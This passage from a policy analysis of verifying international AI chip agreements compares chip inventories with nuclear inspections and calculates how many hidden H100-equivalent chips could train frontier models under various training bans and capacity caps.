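South Africa did not have to declare its past weapons programme, and the Soviet Union denied that it had to declare the missiles it had given away. Even so, only in North Korea and Iraq did inspectors do much to expose an omission. Chips cannot provide evidence like the samples taken in North Korea, because inspectors cannot tell from a chip how many others the same factory made.

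Chips are in some ways easier to verify than nuclear material. They come from few factories and normally have serial numbers, so inspectors can count them without the measurement errors that affected nuclear accounting in South Africa and the United States. In this respect, chips are more like missiles, and the INF and START inspections confirmed missile declarations quickly.

Hidden chips would be harder to find than hidden uranium or missiles. Uranium leaves particles that inspectors can detect long after the material has gone. Baker reports that samples from three suspected Iranian sites all contained processed uranium, which Iran struggled to explain. Chips leave no such traces in a warehouse after they are moved. Banned missiles also have to be flight-tested, and the other side can observe those tests from afar, but stored chips don't need to be tested in the open.

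An undeclared chip is also weaker evidence of cheating than an undeclared enrichment plant. A country has few peaceful reasons to hide a plant, but a university may have forgotten a server or bought it from a smuggler. Armed forces and state agencies controlled nearly all the missiles and bombs in these cases, whereas private companies own most AI chips and resell them. Inspectors would therefore find many more innocent omissions, and a country could more easily pass off a deliberate one as a mistake.

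### Baker's case for optimism

Baker reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement: those that stop the spread of weapons, those that limit American and Russian missiles, and those that ban tests. In each group, the strongest widely used verification system has had no known major failure. For non-proliferation, that system is IAEA inspection under an "additional protocol", which lets inspectors visit many more places than before, including undeclared ones. The older inspections concentrated on declared sites and missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. States began to adopt the protocol in the late 1990s because of the failure in Iraq.

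According to Baker, no state has tried to divert a large quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under the Non-Proliferation Treaty's standard inspections. States seeking nuclear weapons have instead built secret sites. Similarly, if declared data centres were inspected well, a government that meant to cheat would probably keep its extra chips elsewhere.

The record of the strongest verification systems is only limited evidence that they work, because few states have tried to evade them. Baker knows of no state that tried to build a secret plant for making bomb material while under an additional protocol, and of no attempt to exceed the START limits by a wide margin. Even a system that caught three out of three attempts might not be very good, since one that catches only 37% of attempts has about a 5% chance of catching three in a row. Strong inspections may have deterred states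 from cheating, but states may also have had little wish to cheat.

Some violations may also remain secret. Baker argues that this is unlikely for nuclear weapons, because states usually want their enemies to know about a bomb meant to deter them. A government with hidden chips would have much less reason to reveal them, because they would be useful for training a model even if nobody else knew about them, and revealing them could end the agreement.

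The IAEA also gets its leads on undeclared sites mainly from national intelligence agencies, and Baker finds no sign that it has a reliable method of its own for finding them. Checking also takes time. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with additional protocols had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

Baker's optimism about AI depends on preparations that governments have yet to complete, including secure ways to inspect chips and a limited verification system that they can strengthen later. Baker's proposal also relies on mechanisms built into chips, which many chips already in China lack. For nuclear verification, IAEA inspectors began with research reactors, moved on to all declared nuclear facilities, and gained wide powers to look for secret ones only in the 1990s. A baseline inventory of chips would need similar powers to look for undeclared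 chips in its first few months.

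## How large an undeclared stock would matter

The importance of an undeclared stock depends on what its owner could do with it before anyone found it. The time needed to train a model is

*training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × effective speed per chip)*

Chips run below their advertised speed because they spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers reaches half its rated speed, or about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, an assumption they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, 10,000 H100e perform 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. They would take just over a day to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training, and about four months to reach 10<sup>26</sup>.

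A developer who trains with 16-bit numbers at 40% of the rated speed gets only about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second from each H100, so every run takes two and a half times as long. The table gives both results, with the faster rate first.

| Hidden stock | 10<sup>24</sup> operations | 10<sup>25</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 H100e | 116 to 289 days | 3 to 8 years | 32 to 79 years |
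| 1,000 H100e | 12 to 29 days | 116 to 289 days | 3 to 8 years |
| 10,000 H100e | 1.2 to 2.9 days | 12 to 29 days | 116 to 289 days |
| 100,000 H100e | 3 to 7 hours | 1.2 to 2.9 days | 12 to 29 days |

A secret project would probably be slower than this. It would have trouble getting spare parts, and Huawei's chips may perform well below their ratings when used for training. The formula also covers only the final run, but a developer needs computing power for experiments and failed attempts.

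### What 10<sup>26</sup> operations can buy

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026, summarising Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100e could therefore repeat such a training run in four to ten months if its owner knew Anthropic's methods.

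Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), so a Chinese team without Anthropic's methods would probably need more operations to get the same result.

Anthropic's strongest models may also have taken more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power, and noted that the figure includes the later stages of training. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models allows for exceptions among the strongest. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a figure Nesov uses as an example, 10,000 H100e would need 1 to 2.5 years to match it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also considers it likely that the largest training runs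 have passed 10<sup>26</sup>.

Much smaller stocks could train less advanced models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which 1,000 H100e could perform in 46 to 116 days.

Ten thousand H100e is about half a percent of a Chinese stock near two million. ChinaTalk's figures imply a stock of between 1.4 million and 2.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, a range as wide as more than 130 clusters of 10,000 H100e. Even with perfect records of smuggling, the range would be as wide as 57 such clusters. Comparing China's declared total with outside estimates therefore cannot rule out an undeclared cluster of this size, which could train something close to a leading model. Inspectors would have to search for it, and 10,000 H100e is roughly the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect in an undisguised building.

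### A cap on capacity or a ban on training

Whether a half-percent error is tolerable depends on the agreement's purpose. Suppose the agreement caps China's stock at 3 million H100e so that neither country gets far ahead of the other. If China declares 3 million but has another 10,000, it exceeds the cap by a third of a percent. Since the cap limits capacity but does not forbid training, the hidden chips let China do slightly more of what it may already do with its declared chips.

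Even 150,000 hidden H100e, or 5% of the cap, would give China only a modest advantage. Analysts' estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 alone differ by about that much. Negotiators could reasonably accept an error of a few percent under such a cap, because the benefit of cheating grows only in proportion to the number of hidden chips.

A much smaller undeclared stock would matter under a ban on large training runs. Inspectors monitor how declared chips are used, so only undeclared chips can carry out a forbidden run. A stock large enough to finish one such run defeats the purpose of the ban, even if the other 99.5% of the country's chips are perfectly supervised.

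The formula can be turned round to find the smallest stock that matters:

*hidden stock = total operations ÷ (effective speed × time before discovery)*

Suppose inspectors could reliably expose a working project within a year. The table shows how many H100e could finish a run in that time, for the training bans that Koopmanschap and Barten list and for the 10<sup>26</sup> figure in Anthropic's disclosure.

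| Operations | Where the figure comes from | H100e needed | Share of 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | Ban in the MIRI draft | 32 to 79 | 0.002% to 0.004% |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Ban proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues | 320 to 790 | 0.02% to 0.04% |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 3,200 to 7,900 | 0.2% to 0.4% |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | Bans in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* | 32,000 to 79,000 | 1.8% to 4.4% |

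No inspectorate could promise to find 32 H100e, which is four servers. But a developer could break the MIRI draft's limit without building a dangerous model, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect danger, partly to leave a margin for better algorithms. The tolerable error in the inventory should be based on that dangerous level, which they admit nobody knows.

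If the limit is near 10<sup>26</sup> operations, inspectors would have to find clusters of a few thousand H100e, somewhat below what satellites can reliably detect. If it is near 10<sup>27</sup>, a search would have a fair chance of finding a large enough cluster, at least while it was running. A high limit makes an agreement easier to verify, but it also permits more computation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers start at a lower threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations instead of 10<sup>26</sup>, according to IT之家.

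*A Narrow Path* proposes a ceiling on cluster speed of 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10<sup>27</sup> operations. This delay helps with clusters that inspectors can see, but a state that hides chips would presumably ignore the ceiling too.

### One cluster or many small groups

All these times hold only if the hidden chips work together. During training, each chip processes part of the data, and the chips must combine their results before they continue. This takes far more communication than running a finished model. Scher and colleagues point out that, with 2025 algorithms, chips connected by slow enough cables can run models but cannot effectively train them.

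Suppose someone hides 10,000 H100e in 625 groups of 16, each in a different town. At the faster rate, each group needs two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If the groups cannot train a model together, their owner has 625 modest models after two years, whereas the same chips in one data hall would have put more than 6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations into a single model.

The loss is smaller when the sites are larger. In one example, Scher and Thiergart assume that spreading 100,000 H100s over 20 sites raises costs by only 30%, which a determined state would accept. Koopmanschap and Barten expect methods of training over slow connections to improve, so scattered chips may not stay harmless.

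Inspectors enforcing a training ban should therefore consider how the missing chips are grouped as well as how many there are. If 10,000 H100e are missing because hundreds of universities each forgot to declare a server, the declaration is badly wrong but the danger is small. The same number hidden in one disguised factory could be a serious threat. Grouping matters much less under a cap on capacity, because servers in different cities can answer users' requests independently.

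### The same chips three years later

If the agreement tracks every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock cannot grow. Some of its chips fail each year, and the rest become a smaller share of all chips as the total grows. But developers also find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, so each surviving chip can do more.

With *s* as the share of hidden chips that survive each year, *G* as the yearly growth of the total stock and *a* as the yearly improvement in algorithms, after *t* years

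*hidden share = starting share × (s ÷ G)<sup>t</sup>*

*training power = starting power × (s × a)<sup>t</sup>*

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. China's official total grew more slowly over the first nine months of 2026, at about 1.9-fold a year. Scher and colleagues use a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. The next table applies the 2.6-fold and threefold rates to 10,000 hidden H100e in a stock of 2 million. It also assumes a tenth of the hidden chips fail each year, which fits a typical lifespan of several years. The last column uses the faster of the two training rates.

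| Years after the baseline | Working hidden H100e | Share of the total stock | Operations to match a 10<sup>26</sup> model of today | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 116 days |
| 1 | 9,000 | 0.17% | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 43 days |
| 2 | 8,100 | 0.06% | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 16 days |
| 3 | 7,290 | 0.02% | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 6 days |

After three years, the hidden chips make up only 0.02% of the total, but they can train a model of today's standard about 20 times as fast as at the start. With China's slower growth rate, their share would be 0.05% and the training time would be the same.

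Under a ban on training, better algorithms therefore matter more than chip failures. If a tenth of the chips fail each year, failures would outweigh better algorithms only if algorithms improved by less than about 11% a year. If every chip wore out after three years of use, the hidden stock would be gone after three years, but an owner could make it last longer by storing some chips unused and starting them later.

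Under a cap on capacity, better algorithms hardly affect the balance between declared and hidden chips. They also make finished models cheaper to run, which *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures as a fall in the operations needed to solve a given problem, but both groups of chips benefit equally. A hidden stock that initially adds a third of a percent to China's capacity therefore adds no more than that later. If the cap rises with production, growth soon makes the hidden share negligible. If the cap stays at 3 million H100e, only chip failures reduce that share, from 0.33% to 0.24% in three years.

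### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold rate is uncertain, and most of the newer estimates are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, and checks this by looking for later models that matched an earlier one with less computing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers tenfold or more possible. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure, based on tracking which model reached each level of ability with the least computing. That figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels.

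*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) gives an estimate at the low end. Patel and Han trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9-fold a year.

The choice of rate greatly affects the results after three years. The table shows how long the 7,290 surviving H100e would take to train a model that matches one trained today with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. It also shows how long a cluster of 16 H100e would take, which the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared.

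| Yearly improvement | 7,290 hidden H100e | 16 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 23 days | 29 years |
| Threefold | 6 days | 7 years |
| Sixfold | 18 hours | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 1 minute | 8 hours |

The last row is a good reason to doubt that a 60-fold rate could continue for three years. But at a sixfold rate, which is not an extreme estimate, clusters too small to be listed would become a separate problem that even a perfect inventory would not solve. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible eventually if progress continued unabated.

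Small clusters may benefit less from algorithmic progress than these rates suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of past efficiency gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get larger. Someone with 16 H100e would miss much of that benefit, but someone with 10,000 would get most of it, because that many chips are already enough for training runs as large as most of Anthropic's.

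Progress may also be faster in the years ahead than past rates imply. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text before the later stages of training. Their prediction error has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Radar Digital notes that measured capabilities of the finished models have not accelerated as much. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may speed up further as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow.

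An agreement can influence this rate. The MIRI draft restricts research on algorithms for that reason, and if the restrictions worked, the hidden stock would become less capable as its chips failed. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario, would instead make new algorithms public, on the reasoning that inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN objects that Anthropic's figures undermine this reasoning. The objection seems right for a baseline that might miss 10,000 H100e, because publication would give the hidden cluster's owner methods it would otherwise have to invent or steal.

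Without restrictions on research, the inventory would have to include smaller clusters every year. At the threefold rate, the MIRI draft's threshold of 16 H100e would have to fall to about 0.6 H100e after three years, which is less than one Ascend 910C.
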